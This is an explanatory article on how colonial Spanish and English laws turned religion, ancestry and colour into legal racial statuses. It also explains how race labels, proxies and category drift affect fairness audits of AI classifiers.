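# Racial categories made by colonial law and the group labels used in AI

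## What are legal status categories, proxies and group labels?

Racial categories are groups into which people sort one another by supposed descent and appearance. Many of today's categories go back to colonial governments in the Americas, which assigned their subjects legal statuses that determined who owed tribute, who could hold office, and who could be enslaved. Over generations, some of these statuses came to be treated as races. Modern governments also draw up racial categories, mostly for censuses and for enforcing anti-discrimination laws, and the people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems often borrow them.

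Suppose a man named Tomás Romero appears in three records that in reality would be two centuries apart. A priest in northern Mexico baptises him in 1801 and writes "mulato" in the register because he takes Tomás's father to be mulato. On a United States census form, Tomás ticks "Hispanic or Latino" and, under race, "American Indian", since his mother's family are Opata, an Indigenous people of Sonora. A statistical model estimates from his surname alone that there is a 93 percent chance he is Hispanic. The records differ in who made the label, what they accepted as evidence, and what the label was for. The first was used to rank him in colonial society, the second to count a population, and the third to fill a gap in a bank's files so that somebody can check the bank for discrimination.

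Real priests varied at least this much. *Race/Caste and the Creation and Meaning of Identity in Colonial Spanish America* (Jackson, 1995) examines the parish registers of Sonora, then a frontier province of New Spain. At Sahuaripa, one priest called none of the newborns he baptised between 1807 and 1813 "mestizo", while his successor used the word for 34 percent of those he baptised. Priests usually gave children the father's category, but not always. Among eleven mixed couples with children in the mission censuses of 1801, the priest recorded the father's category for the children in seven cases, the mother's in three, and no category in one.

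Frederick (2011), in *Without Impediment*, found that priests in a sample of baptisms from Teziutlán, in eastern Mexico, gave a racial label to 85 of 112 foundlings but only 22 of 586 children with known parents. Presumably the parents' standing usually made a child's category clear without a label, but priests could not infer a foundling's category this way.

### Status, race and the list of options

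A legal status category is a class of people defined by the rights, duties or disabilities the law attaches to them. Examples include slave, tribute payer and Scheduled Caste. Scheduled Caste is the Indian constitution's term for listed castes, most of them once treated as untouchable, whose members can claim reserved places. A legal status category need not describe how people look or live. According to Jackson, "indio" was strictly a legal and fiscal category in Cochabamba, in what is now Bolivia. Men in this category paid tribute from age 18 to 50, and the number of "indios" fell as the tribute system gradually declined in the nineteenth century.

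A group label is the value a dataset records for a person's race, ethnicity or caste. It may be self-reported, meaning that the person stated it, or ascribed, meaning that an official, an onlooker or a model assigned it. The two can soon differ. In 1797 Spanish officials recorded a party of settlers bound for Alta California as people of mixed ancestry. When the settlers landed at Monterey, where nobody knew them, most said they were Spaniards.

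*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) adapts a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth to divide race into finer dimensions: the identity a person would give in an open question, the box they tick on a form, the race they believe others see, the race strangers see at a glance, the race people infer after hearing an accent or learning a surname, and physical features such as skin colour. Each suits a different inquiry. A landlord who turns away an applicant at the door acts on what he sees, so observed race may suit a study of that kind of discrimination better than a census answer. Researchers usually treat self-report as the reference and call any mismatch between it and an assigned label misclassification. This convention is sensible, but self-report isn't the right measure for every purpose.

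Often nobody knows which kind of label a dataset contains. The best-known dispute in the field began when the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, for racial bias. ProPublica used race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of its journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) want datasets to record who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. They regard a label as a record of an event, which seems right for both the sheriff's records and the Sonora registers.

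Whoever assigns a label must choose from a taxonomy, a fixed list of groups. A taxonomy is coarse when each group contains very different populations. American mortgage data have separate codes for Chinese, Filipino, Korean and Vietnamese applicants, and for Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a study of fairness in lending, merged these codes into five groups and counted anyone with a Hispanic code as Hispanic, whatever race they had entered. Some of its later analysis kept only Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. That comparison excludes a Black Cuban applicant because a rule that simplifies the data counts her as Hispanic, regardless of how a loan officer might have treated her.

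### What a fairness test does with the label

Most of the systems discussed here are classifiers, programs that take facts about a person and return a decision or a score. Engineers commonly build them by supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with inputs and a target label, which is the outcome they want to predict. For a loan, the inputs might be income, debts and years in a job, and the target label might be whether the borrower repaid. A learning procedure adjusts the program to fit the past outcomes as closely as it can, and the engineers then run it on new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A lending classifier can err by approving someone who will default (a false positive) or by refusing someone who would have repaid (a false negative).

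Add a group label to each case and a fairness audit becomes possible, that is, a test of whether decisions or errors differ between groups. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (2025) describes this conversion of race into measurable categories as common practice in fairness research. The simplest audit compares selection rates:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

In words, the probability of selection for a person in group A equals the probability for a person in group B. Researchers call this demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different test, which looks only at people who turn out to be qualified:

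P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

Each side of this equation is a true positive rate. Among people who would repay a loan, it is the share the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues objected to equal selection rates for two reasons. A lender could meet that standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And where repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor would fail the standard, though it would always satisfy equal true positive rates.

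They call their own measure "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the decision, the outcome and the group label. They prove that it therefore cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same numbers for different reasons. Because the measure uses so few inputs, changing the group labels alone can also change its result.

For example, suppose ten people apply for loans. Ada, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eli are in group A, and Fay, Gus, Hal, Ida and Jon are in group B. The lender approves Ada, Ben, Fay and Gus, who would all repay. It refuses the other six, of whom Cal and Hal would repay and four would default. Both measures are equal across the two groups. Now suppose a clerk moves one person from A to B and the lender's decisions stay the same.

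| Who moves to group B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Ben (qualified, approved) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Cal (qualified, refused) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Dee (unqualified, refused) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

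If Ben moves, the lender appears to favour group B by two to one. That would fail the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. If Cal moves instead, the lender appears to favour group A. Dee's move changes the selection rates but not the true positive rates, because true positive rates count only qualified people. Among ten thousand borrowers, relabelling one person would barely change these rates. At that scale, it matters whether the people who change groups differ from those who stay, and a rule such as "anyone with a Hispanic code is Hispanic" consistently moves a particular kind of person.

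### Two meanings of "proxy"

A proxy is something recorded or observed that people use in place of what they want to know. In writing about AI and race, the word refers to two different substitutions.

A proxy is a stand-in for race. Baptism once stood for "English" in some colonies, and a postcode among a classifier's inputs can stand in for race today, whether or not the engineers intended it. A proxy may also supply the group label itself. Where a lender's files don't record race, auditors estimate it from surname and address, commonly with a formula called BISG. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) is about audits that rely on such estimates.

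The other substitution concerns the target label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the target, which is what a system claims to predict, from the variable that represents it in the data. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a widely used American health-care algorithm relied on patients' medical costs as a proxy for medical need, and that it underrated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

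The same fairness formula can contain both substitutions. For example, "Group A" may be guessed from surnames while "qualified" means "expensive to treat". An audit could then find equal true positive rates among high-cost patients but miss sick people whose costs were low because they had never received much care. Better group labels would not fix this, because the error comes from using cost to measure need. Even with a better measure of need, patients whom the surname model had put in the wrong group would remain misclassified.

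### How a category drifts

Category drift is change over time in who a category covers, in the evidence used to place people in it, or in the name used for the same sorting. The distinction comes from computer scientists who maintain large vocabularies for databases. In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) divide a concept's meaning into its members, its defining properties and its name. In their example, the European Union grew from 25 member countries to 27, changed from an economic arrangement to a political one, and changed its name from European Community to European Union.

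For racial categories, evidence is a more useful heading than defining properties, because an official can keep the definition and still change what counts as proof. The three forms of drift look like this:

- *Changed membership.* In 1977 the US government adopted a standard list of five groups, one of which was "Asian and Pacific Islanders". A revision in 1997 gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders a category of their own, as Hanna and colleagues recount. The people it moved had not changed in any way.
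- *Changed evidence.* Until 1950 American census-takers judged race mainly by looking. The 1960 census began asking people to identify themselves, which one sociologist called a "fundamental redefinition of race", even where the words on the form stayed put.
- *Changed name.* In 1796 the priest at Cocospera, in Sonora, described the non-Indigenous residents as "gente de razón", people of reason. Five years later a new priest called the same population "mulato".

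Real cases mix these. "Gente de razón" distinguished people from mission Indians, whereas "mulato" asserted African descent, so changing the word at Cocospera also changed what the record claimed about people. A group's size can also change without drift, when people die or leave. Jackson argues that much of the decline in the count of "indios" in Cochabamba was instead reclassification, with peasants passing from "indio" to "mestizo" on paper as tribute and land policy changed.

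A change in a category's meaning is hardest to spot when its name stays the same. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that a race field can persist in a database while its meaning shifts between social, administrative and biological. A program reading the field will find the same codes as before and won't flag the change.

Some drift is predictable, at least in tidy settings. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach (2015) trained classifiers on old versions of 139 vocabularies, including the occupations in Dutch historical censuses, to predict which concepts would change in the next version. They report scores of 0.79 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the classifiers predicted only whether a concept would change, not in which direction, and a list of occupations carries less political weight than a list of races.

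It can also be unclear whether a category that has changed is still the same category. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues count two versions as one concept if a core of "rigid" properties stays fixed. Wang, Schlobach and Klein allow for that view, but also for the view that each version is a new concept closely resembling the last. Races have no agreed core of this kind. Anyone comparing the Asian population of the United States in 1990 and 2000 has to decide whether to add Pacific Islanders back in, and the growth rate depends on that decision.

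## How did Spain turn religion into ancestry, and ancestry into legal status?

In medieval Castile, a Jew who accepted baptism became, in principle, a full Christian. In 1391 rioters attacked Jews across the Spanish kingdoms, and many converted to stay alive. More converted in the decades up to 1492, when the Crown expelled Jews who still refused baptism. These converts and their children, the conversos, could compete for offices that the law had closed to Jews, and their dress, houses and food no longer set them apart. *La limpieza de sangre. Problemas de interpretación* (Hering Torres, 2011) traces the idea of blood purity to the suspicion and envy this caused. Because neighbours could no longer identify Jews by how they lived, they began to ask who had Jewish ancestors.

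### The Toledo statute of 1449

In January 1449 Alonso Cota, a converso tax collector, tried to collect an unpopular royal levy in Toledo, and a crowd burned his house. A nobleman, Pedro Sarmiento, took over the revolt and on 5 June proclaimed the Sentencia-Estatuto ("judgment and statute"), which barred conversos "of the lineage of the Jews" from public and private office. The stated reason was that they were "suspect in the faith" and would use their posts to harm Old Christians, people with no known Jewish or Muslim forebears. Fourteen men lost their offices.

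Church practice already allowed a temporary probation for new converts, but the Toledo rule also applied to their descendants, however remote. Pope Nicholas V issued three bulls upholding the conversos' rights and excommunicated those who had taken part in the revolt. The theological objection was that baptism makes a person a Christian, so a law that treats some baptised people as half-Jewish denies the power of the sacrament. The jurist Alonso Díaz de Montalvo argued that a baptised Jew and a baptised pagan must have the same standing. The king's secretary, himself of converso origin, pointed out that many of Castile's great noble families had converso ancestors too.

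The rule spread despite these arguments. The king approved the Toledo statute in 1451. The college of San Bartolomé in Salamanca adopted a purity rule in 1482, the Dominicans in 1489 and the Franciscans in 1525. Cathedrals, military orders and some provinces did the same. Each body decided for itself, so the rules differed. The Inquisition's 1484 regulations were narrower than Toledo's, since they excluded only people it had convicted and their children and grandchildren. In 1547 the archbishop of Toledo persuaded his cathedral chapter to admit only Old Christians "without race of Jew or Moor". The vote was 24 to 10. The pope confirmed that statute the next year, a century after Nicholas V had condemned the city's first one.

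Hering Torres finds *raza* ("race") in a book of 1438 as a word for lineage, good or bad, and in a dictionary of 1495 as a word for a flaw in cloth. By the middle of the sixteenth century, writers on purity had combined the two senses, and *raza* meant an inherited defect rather than what "race" means now. Old Christians therefore had no *raza*, because they were considered pure.

### How a candidate proved purity

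An institution with a purity statute required a *probanza*, an inquiry into the candidate's ancestry. Two or three generations after the conversions, few people knew for certain whose great-grandfather had been a Jew, so investigators relied heavily on what the neighbours said. Hering Torres follows one such inquiry through the Inquisition's files.

In August 1612 a priest named Francisco Fernández de Ribera applied to be the Inquisition's notary in Jódar, a small town in Andalusia. He submitted a genealogy and paid 200 silver reales. Investigators then asked witnesses eleven questions, including whether he was legitimate, whether the Inquisition had ever sentenced a relative, and whether his family were Old Christians "without race or stain" and commonly reputed to be so. Of the first 26 witnesses, two abstained and the rest spoke against him. They said his forebears had been tailors, traders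 and shoemakers, which people thought of as Jewish trades, and that some had worn the *sambenito*, the garment the Inquisition imposed on penitents. They also said his parents had lived near a chapel that had once been a synagogue, and one witness had heard that relatives used to visit a Jewish kinsman in Oran, in North Africa.

Fernández de Ribera appealed. He said that two of the hostile witnesses had asked to marry his daughter and resented being refused, and that the investigator was a friend of his enemies. The Inquisition took the investigator off the case, but its prosecutor then declared Fernández de Ribera a notorious converso who deserved punishment for daring to apply. In December, the candidate produced a genealogy from the mayor of Jaén, along with 42 new witnesses who testified that his blood was clean. Four years later he sent in baptismal records and wills. In 1630 a notary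 wrote that none of this justified reopening the matter.

The 42 favourable witnesses and a file of documents could not outweigh the first 26 interviews. The investigators wanted to know about ancestry, but most of their evidence was a proxy for it, such as a trade, a street or a rumour. Because the questionnaire asked about reputation, a family quarrel could lead to somebody being judged impure. Some converso families bribed officials or had genealogies forged in order to be judged pure.

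### Who counted as pure in Spanish America

The rule ran into a difficulty when Spaniards took it across the Atlantic. The Crown justified its American empire partly by the duty to convert the Indians. If baptism could not make a reliable Christian of a Jew's grandson, why would it work on them? Missionaries answered that Indians, unlike Jews and Muslims, had no rival religion to cling to and were impressionable enough to learn a new one. (The same argument allowed some of them to recommend beating Indians, as one would schoolchildren.)

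Colonial authorities later declared the Indian nobility equal in purity to Old Christians. Hering Torres takes this from the historian María Elena Martínez, whose work he credits with reconnecting the Spanish and American histories of purity of blood. In Martínez's account, colonists adapted this Spanish religious rule to the population they governed, and it did not treat all Indians alike. She also found that some institutions classed Indians as New Christians and refused them posts for that reason.

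Practice also differed by region. In 1766 a witness in New Granada, roughly modern Colombia, swore that a couple were free of "all bad race, of Indian, Black or Mulatto". *De abuelos mulatos, nietos indios* (Torres Franco, 2019) reports that in western Mexico, by contrast, Indians, Spaniards and the children of the two all counted as clean, and only labels that implied African descent marked a person as unclean.

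Africans had fewer defenders, and the law increasingly tied them to slavery. The Crown restricted the enslavement of Indians from 1528 and banned it in 1542, while the trade in Africans grew. By 1570 Mexico City had more enslaved Africans than Spaniards. Writers on purity also used blackness as a comparison. In 1614 Prudencio de Sandoval, a Spanish bishop, wrote that the descendants of Jews kept their ancestors' bad inclinations just as Black people kept their colour, even after repeated unions with whites. He used skin colour to make an invisible inheritance seem obvious. Investigators in Spain had to ask about a candidate's dead ancestors. In the colonies, especially from the late seventeenth century, officials treated colour itself as evidence of impurity, so an investigator in New Granada could also consider the candidate's appearance. Hering Torres regards this use of colour as the main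 American change to the rule.

He still could not stop at looking. Colonial clerks recorded a person's *calidad*, or "quality", a judgment that took in lineage and colour but also dress, occupation, wealth and conduct. A good deal depended on the result:

- *Tribute.* Indians owed it and mestizos, people of Spanish and Indian descent, did not. In parts of Mexico free people of African descent owed it as well. In Aguascalientes they paid 24 reales and Indians only 16, so it was cheaper to be an Indian. In Chihuahua Indians had to pay by working on distant estates, and there some preferred to be recorded as mulatto.
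- *Office and education.* Universities, the priesthood and professions such as surgeon and notary were, on paper, for whites with clean blood.
- *Marriage.* A royal decree of 1776 required anyone under 25 to get parental consent or risk disinheritance, which discouraged matches between people of different calidad.
- *Freedom.* A child took the mother's status, so an enslaved man could have free children with an Indian woman. According to Vasy de la Cruz (2024), in *Comprar la blancura*, a review of Ann Twinam's history of legal whitening, the Crown issued fifteen decrees between 1563 and 1697 to limit contact between Africans and Indians.

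### One person, several labels

Spanish officials and artists often set out the results of racial mixture in tables. Joaquín de Finestrad, a friar writing in New Granada in 1789, started from the mulatto, the child of a Black and a white parent. The child of a mulatto and a white was a *tercerón*, that of a tercerón and a white a *cuarterón*, and that of a cuarterón and a white a *quinterón*. The child of a quinterón and a white was simply Spanish, "outside all race of Black". In this scheme African ancestry stopped counting at one part in thirty-two, whereas the Toledo statute had no such cut-off for Jewish ancestry.

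Modern historians took these tables as the plan of a "caste system". Frederick dates the common use of the phrase *sistema de castas* only to the 1970s. When researchers began to link the baptism, marriage and burial records of the same families, they had trouble finding this system in them.

Torres Franco compared the labels given to family members in the registers of Encarnación, a parish in western Mexico, from 1778 to 1822. The clergy there baptised José Manuel Chaves as a Spaniard on 15 June 1800 and buried him as an Indian on 10 July. The same two men signed both entries, so a change of priest cannot explain the different labels. In 31 percent of the parish's families, brothers and sisters had different labels. Among 41 couples in which both partners were mulatto, 32 had children with a mixture of labels, seven had only Indian children, and one had only mulatto children. María de la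 Luz Dávila and Dionicio Aguilera, both free mulattos, had eight children between 1803 and 1820, whom the registers list as two mulattos, two mestizos, three Indians and a Spaniard.

Together, such entries changed the apparent makeup of the population. Free mulattos made up 11 percent of baptisms up to 1800 and 4.4 percent afterwards, while the parish as a whole doubled in size. Torres Franco found no epidemic, emigration or fall in marriages to explain the drop. Mulattos' grandchildren were still in the parish, mostly recorded as "Indian". The fall continued after the government abolished tribute in 1810, which counts against tribute as the explanation, although the rates in neighbouring Aguascalientes make it plausible.

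Historians disagree about who did the relabelling. David Carbajal, who studied a mining town, thinks priests judged by appearance, while Norma Castillo Palma thinks parents negotiated. Evidence from Encarnación gives some support to both views. Some siblings had four different labels among them, which suggests that priests relied on a passing impression of each baby, since parents seeking advancement would presumably have wanted the best label for all their children. But when a Spanish man married a mulatto woman, 62.5 percent of their children were recorded as Spanish, compared with 19 percent when the mother was the Spanish parent. A baby's appearance doesn't depend on which parent is Spanish, so social standing must have mattered too. At weddings, the priest may simply have changed one spouse's label to match the other's. María de San Carlos Chavarría was recorded as Indian at her baptism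 in 1803 and as Spanish when she married a Spaniard in 1822.

Encarnación's case was not unusual. *Mestizaje y calidad en la parroquia de Santa María Tepetlaoxtoc* reconstructs three family histories from another Mexican parish, in which some people had as many as four labels in a lifetime. The labels still mattered in marriage, especially to families with property and honour to protect. In the marriage records of Teziutlán, Frederick counted 53 Spaniards who had the title *don* or *doña* or whose parents had it, and all but one married another Spaniard. Among Spaniards without such titles, 36 percent married non-Spaniards.

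By then, some officials in late colonial New Granada had stopped making the finer distinctions and grouped free mestizos, mulattos and others as "free people of all colours", a much coarser taxonomy than Finestrad's.

### The price list of 1795

Most people who changed label did so without asking permission, but a few applied to the king. In 1760 a royal decree, quoted in Not Even Past, cleared Manuel Baez, a Cuban, of "the defect that you suffer from birth". The historian Ann Twinam has collected the petitions of those who followed him. According to her reconstruction in *Purchasing Whiteness*, the practice began with men of African descent who wanted to work as surgeons or notaries. Royal lawyers granted exemptions case by case, then began to charge for them. In 1795 the Crown put them on a list of favours for sale in the Americas called the *gracias al sacar*, roughly "permission to leave"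 one condition for another.

The price list had 71 items, and the last two concerned colour. A *pardo*, a person of partly African descent, could buy release from that status for 500 reales, and a *quinterón* could do so for 800. Making an illegitimate child legitimate cost 4,000. Historians puzzled for decades over why whiteness cost so much less than legitimacy, and why the lighter-skinned applicant paid more. One guess was that a *quinterón*, being almost white already, would pay extra for certainty. Twinam concludes that clerks were codifying precedents from modest exemptions for tradesmen whom the colonies needed, and that nobody had designed a policy of whitening. In 1801 the Crown raised the prices.

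Very few people used the list. Historians knew of four cases before Twinam's search, in which she found forty full or partial petitions. Vasy de la Cruz counts 17 petitions before 1795 and 23 after. The Crown granted nine and earned 8,500 reales in total, about the price of two legitimations. Most applicants already had social standing. Pedro Antonio de Ayarza, a merchant in Panama with twenty years in the militia, petitioned so that his son Joseph Ponciano could take his degree at Bogotá. Senior officials testified that associating with Ayarza did not lower their own standing, and Joseph Ponciano got his decree in 1797.

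Buying a decree of whiteness did not always secure the privileges that came with it. Diego Mexías Bejarano bought one in Caracas, but the university there still refused to admit his son in 1805. The Caracas city council had protested against advancement for pardos since 1788, before the price list existed. Officials in Madrid insisted that buyers should receive the privileges they had paid for, but they also grew more cautious and granted whiteness to only two applicants between 1803 and 1806 (Díaz Santos 2025, *Comprar la blancura*).

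Petitioners seldom challenged the rule. They argued that their services outweighed their "defect", which meant accepting that African descent was one. *Can Money Whiten?*, a study of the practice in Venezuela, therefore argues that the sale of exemptions helped justify the hierarchy even as it let some people rise within it. The general rule began to weaken only in January 1812, when the Spanish parliament at Cádiz opened universities and the clergy to people of African descent, though it had just denied them automatic citizenship. In Encarnación, the priests stopped writing labels in 1822, after Mexico's new government banned the practice.

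### Was purity of blood already racial in 1449?

Historians have argued over whether the Spanish doctrine was racial since at least 1940, when Cecil Roth called it "racial antisemitism" and compared it to the Nazis' Aryan laws. Guido Kisch replied in 1943 that neither church law nor secular law in the Middle Ages had a concept of race. Francisco Márquez Villanueva later took Kisch's side, arguing that hostility to conversos was social and religious and did not rest on a belief in permanent biological traits.

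Those who think the rule began as religious and became racial later can cite the statute's own reasoning, in which Sarmiento's followers said they distrusted the conversos' faith. The word raza does not appear in their text, and most talk of tainted bodies came after 1580, when writers claimed that impurity passed through a wet nurse's milk. The division of all humankind into a few physical types came later still, so María Eugenia Chaves, a historian of slavery in the region, thinks it anachronistic to speak of race in the colonies before about 1750. The price list has also been used as evidence for this view. The anthropologist Emilio Willems reasoned that a legal process cannot remove biological inferiority, so people who sold exemptions from impurity cannot have thought impurity was biological.

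The opposing case, that the rule was racial, rests on how it operated. Under the Toledo statute, a converso who believed sincerely, lived blamelessly and raised devout children could never hold office, and neither could the children. Its defenders explained this by saying that ancestry shaped conduct. They drew on theology and the medicine of bodily humours rather than genetics, but nineteenth-century race science was not much better founded, and people readily call that racial. Willems's argument is also weaker than it looks, because pardoning one man's "defect" does not mean that a king had stopped believing in it.

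Both sides can quote the same sentence of the statute, because it gives a religious reason for a hereditary test. The test seems to matter more for the history of a legal status, since it decided who lost their posts. On that view, the essential step came in 1449. But nobility was hereditary too. The 1438 book that uses raza to mean lineage also claims that a ploughman's son will be a ploughman at heart wherever he grows up, yet few historians would call Castilian peasants a race.

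Hering Torres speaks of racisms in the plural. In his view, purity of blood was more than ordinary snobbery because it rested on the belief that impurity spread by inheritance, like a disease, and corrupted people whom the church had already accepted. He calls the Spanish version an anti-Jewish racism, and the American version, with its attention to colour and calidad, a colonial racism that grew out of it.

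## How did "Christian" and "English" become "white" in colonial law?

Unlike Spanish colonists, the English settlers of Virginia had no body of slave law to draw on. In Catholic colonies the church baptised enslaved people, at least in theory, so being a Christian did not make anyone free. Early English slave owners mostly kept slaves out of the church and used religion to distinguish themselves from the people they enslaved. In their laws they called themselves "English" or "Christian" and called Africans "negroes", from the Spanish for black. These words refer to a nation, a religion and a colour, so one person could fit two of them. Teaching Legal History's *Defining Race & Lifelong Servitude in the Colonial Americas* (2024) points out that "Christian" was an especially unstable legal category because non-Christians could convert.

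### Christians who sued for their freedom

In 1644 Manuel, a Virginian described in the records as a "mulatto", sued for his freedom on the ground that he was a Christian. In *Becoming Black and Christian in Virginia*, Gross and de la Fuente cite his suit as an early example of such claims.

In the mid-1650s, Elizabeth Key made a claim to freedom that reached the legislature. She was the daughter of Thomas Key, a white colonist, and a Black woman who was presumably enslaved. When she was six, her father bound her to another colonist for nine years. She was still in service nineteen years later, when her latest master died and his executors tried to sell her. According to *Evolution of Slavery in the Law*, a set of Rutgers University lecture notes, her lawyer, William Greensted, argued that the nine years had long since ended, that under English common law a child took the father's status,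 and that a Christian could not hold a fellow Christian as a slave for life.

A county jury freed Key, but the colony's General Court ruled that she was a slave. Greensted petitioned the legislature, which ordered a new trial, and the estate gave up its claim rather than go through another trial. The finding in Key's favour mentioned that she could give "a very good account of her fayth". She was free by 1656 and married Greensted.

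In March 1662 (1661 in the calendar the colony used), the Virginia Assembly freed Metappin, a Powhatan Indian whom the king of another Indian nation had sold for life to a colonist named Elizabeth Short. The Assembly freed him because the king had no power to sell him, and because Metappin spoke perfect English and was "desiring baptism".

Religion helped in these cases, but Key also had an expired contract and an English father, and Metappin's seller had no right to sell him. It is hard to know whether faith alone would have freed either of them. A planter with baptised slaves could still see a risk that baptism would help them win their freedom.

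### How Virginia cut the tie between baptism and freedom

The Assembly first addressed whether children could inherit freedom from their fathers. In December 1662, citing "some doubts" about the children of Englishmen and Black women, it made every child born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". This benefited owners of enslaved women, who now owned any child those women bore, even if the owner was the father. Children of enslaved mothers could no longer argue, as Key's lawyer had, that a free father made them free. The Assembly didn't name Key's case, so we can only infer that it had her in mind.

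The same act doubled the fine for "any christian" who had sex outside marriage with "a negro man or woman". The legislators wrote as if nobody could be both Christian and "negro", though Key was both.

In 1667, after more "doubts", the Assembly declared that baptism "doth not alter the condition of the person". Enslaved Christians could no longer claim freedom on the grounds that they had been baptized. The Assembly hoped that missionaries would gain converts, because owners no longer had to fear losing a slave through baptism.

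By then the legislators had also begun to separate free Black people from other free people. In 1668 they ruled that free Black women must go on paying a tax from which most English women were exempt, because such women "ought not in all respects" to enjoy the exemptions "of the English". Two years later they ruled that no free "negroe or Indian though baptised" could buy "christian servants". Most of these servants were Europeans who owed several years' labour in return for their passage, and they were now assured that they would never have a Black or Indian master. The law disadvantaged people like Anthony Johnson, a Black landowner who had imported English servants and received fifty acres for each.

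By the time of the 1670 law, "Christian" had come to mean something close to "European". The law makes no sense if read literally, because a baptised African was a Christian. It also allowed free Africans and Indians to buy servants "of their owne nation", which suggests that the legislators thought of Christians as a nation too.

Another act of 1670 used "Christian" in its religious sense. It enslaved for life "all servants not being christians" who arrived by ship. Captives who came by land, mostly Indians, served twelve years, or until age thirty if they were children. This left a gap, because an African baptised in the Caribbean could say he was already a Christian when he landed.

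The Assembly closed the gap in 1682. It dropped the special terms for Indians and moved the test back to the moment when a Christian first bought the captive. Courts now had to ask whether the captive's "parentage and native country" were Christian at that moment, and a later conversion made no difference. The change helped slave traders and buyers, and it harmed Indians whom their neighbours sold to the English and Africans who had converted on the way. The law exempted "Turkes and Moores" from countries at peace with the king, although most of them were Muslims, so the legislators were evidently not trying to enslave every non-Christian.

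The 1682 law still relied on the word "christian", but it now judged people by where and to whom they were born rather than by their own faith. Birthplace and parentage had become a proxy for being African or Indian, much as Spanish investigators had judged lifelong Catholics by a great-grandfather's religion.

### "English or other white"

"White" entered Virginia's statutes in April 1691, in an act about runaway slaves. Virtual Jamestown's collection *Laws on Slavery* has the full text. Any free "English or other white man or woman" who married "a negroe, mulatto, or Indian" had to leave the colony permanently within three months. A free English woman who had a child outside marriage by a Black or mulatto man owed fifteen pounds or five years' service, and her child had to serve until the age of thirty. The Crown, the parish and the informer shared the money. The act also made it harder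 for enslaved people to gain freedom, because an owner who freed a slave now had to pay to send that person out of Virginia within six months.

The phrase "other white" covered Europeans whom "English" left out. Virginia had once made some of them serve longer than the English. According to House of Russell's *Virginia Statutes on Slaves and Servants*, the Assembly ruled in 1655 that Irish servants over sixteen who came without a written contract must serve six years, a year or two longer than English ones. It later extended the rule to all foreigners. In 1660 it repealed the rule, which was discouraging immigration, and promised that servants "of what christian nation soever" would serve no longer than the English. The law had therefore already used "Christian" to group Europeans together. By 1691 some Africans were Christians, so the word worked poorly for keeping Africans out of that group.

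In 1680 the Assembly ordered thirty lashes for any "negroe or other slave" who raised a hand "against any christian". On its face, this also protected a baptised Black man. In 1705 the Assembly changed the wording to "any christian, not being negro, mulatto, or Indian", and made the law apply to free people of colour as well as slaves who committed the offence.

The 1705 rule comes from a long act on servants and slaves, usually called Virginia's slave code. In the same session, the legislature passed several other acts that sorted people by descent or religion, but it didn't use consistent terms.

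| What the 1705 rule governed | Words that did the sorting | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaving new arrivals | "not christians in their native country" | Importers and buyers of slaves | Africans who converted after leaving home |
| Holding public office | "any negro, mulatto or Indian" | White candidates | Free people of colour, including Christians |
| Buying servants | "christian white servant" | White servants, who went free if a barred buyer bought them | Free Black and Indian buyers, Jews and Muslims |
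| Whipping a servant naked without a magistrate's order | "christian white servant" | White servants, who could collect forty shillings | Other servants, whom the rule did not protect |
| Giving evidence in court | "negroes, mulattoes and Indian servants, and others, not being christians" | Anyone they might have testified against | Those witnesses, and convicted Catholics |
| Marriage | "English, or other white man or woman" | The parish, which received the fine | Mixed couples, whose white partner went to prison for six months |

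The marriage rule no longer mentioned Indians, although the 1691 act had. The act on public office did exclude them and contained the colony's first definition of a mulatto, which counted African descent back to a great-grandparent but Indian descent only to a parent.

### Barbados ties the vote to whiteness

Barbados passed the first comprehensive slave code in the English colonies in 1661. The governor, Humphrey Walrond, had written it with his council. According to Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*, the first assembly he called refused to ratify it, so he dismissed that assembly and called another, which passed the code along with a separate act for servants.

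The code called Africans "heathenish" and "brutish". It ordered a severe whipping for any Black person who struck "any Christian", and for a second offence the constable was also to slit the offender's nose and burn their face. This wording benefited European servants as well as their masters. Many of the servants were Catholics, who had few other advantages on a Protestant island.

Slave owners therefore had a strong interest in keeping slaves unbaptised. In 1675 the governor said that converts would "rebel and cut our throats". The next year the colony banned Quakers from bringing Black people to their meetings (Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, a database of colonial statutes). In 1677 an English ruling gave owners another reason to insist on the difference in religion. According to the University of Maryland, the Court of King's Bench ruled in Butts v. Penny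 that "negroes" were infidels, and so aliens outside the law's protection whom others could own.

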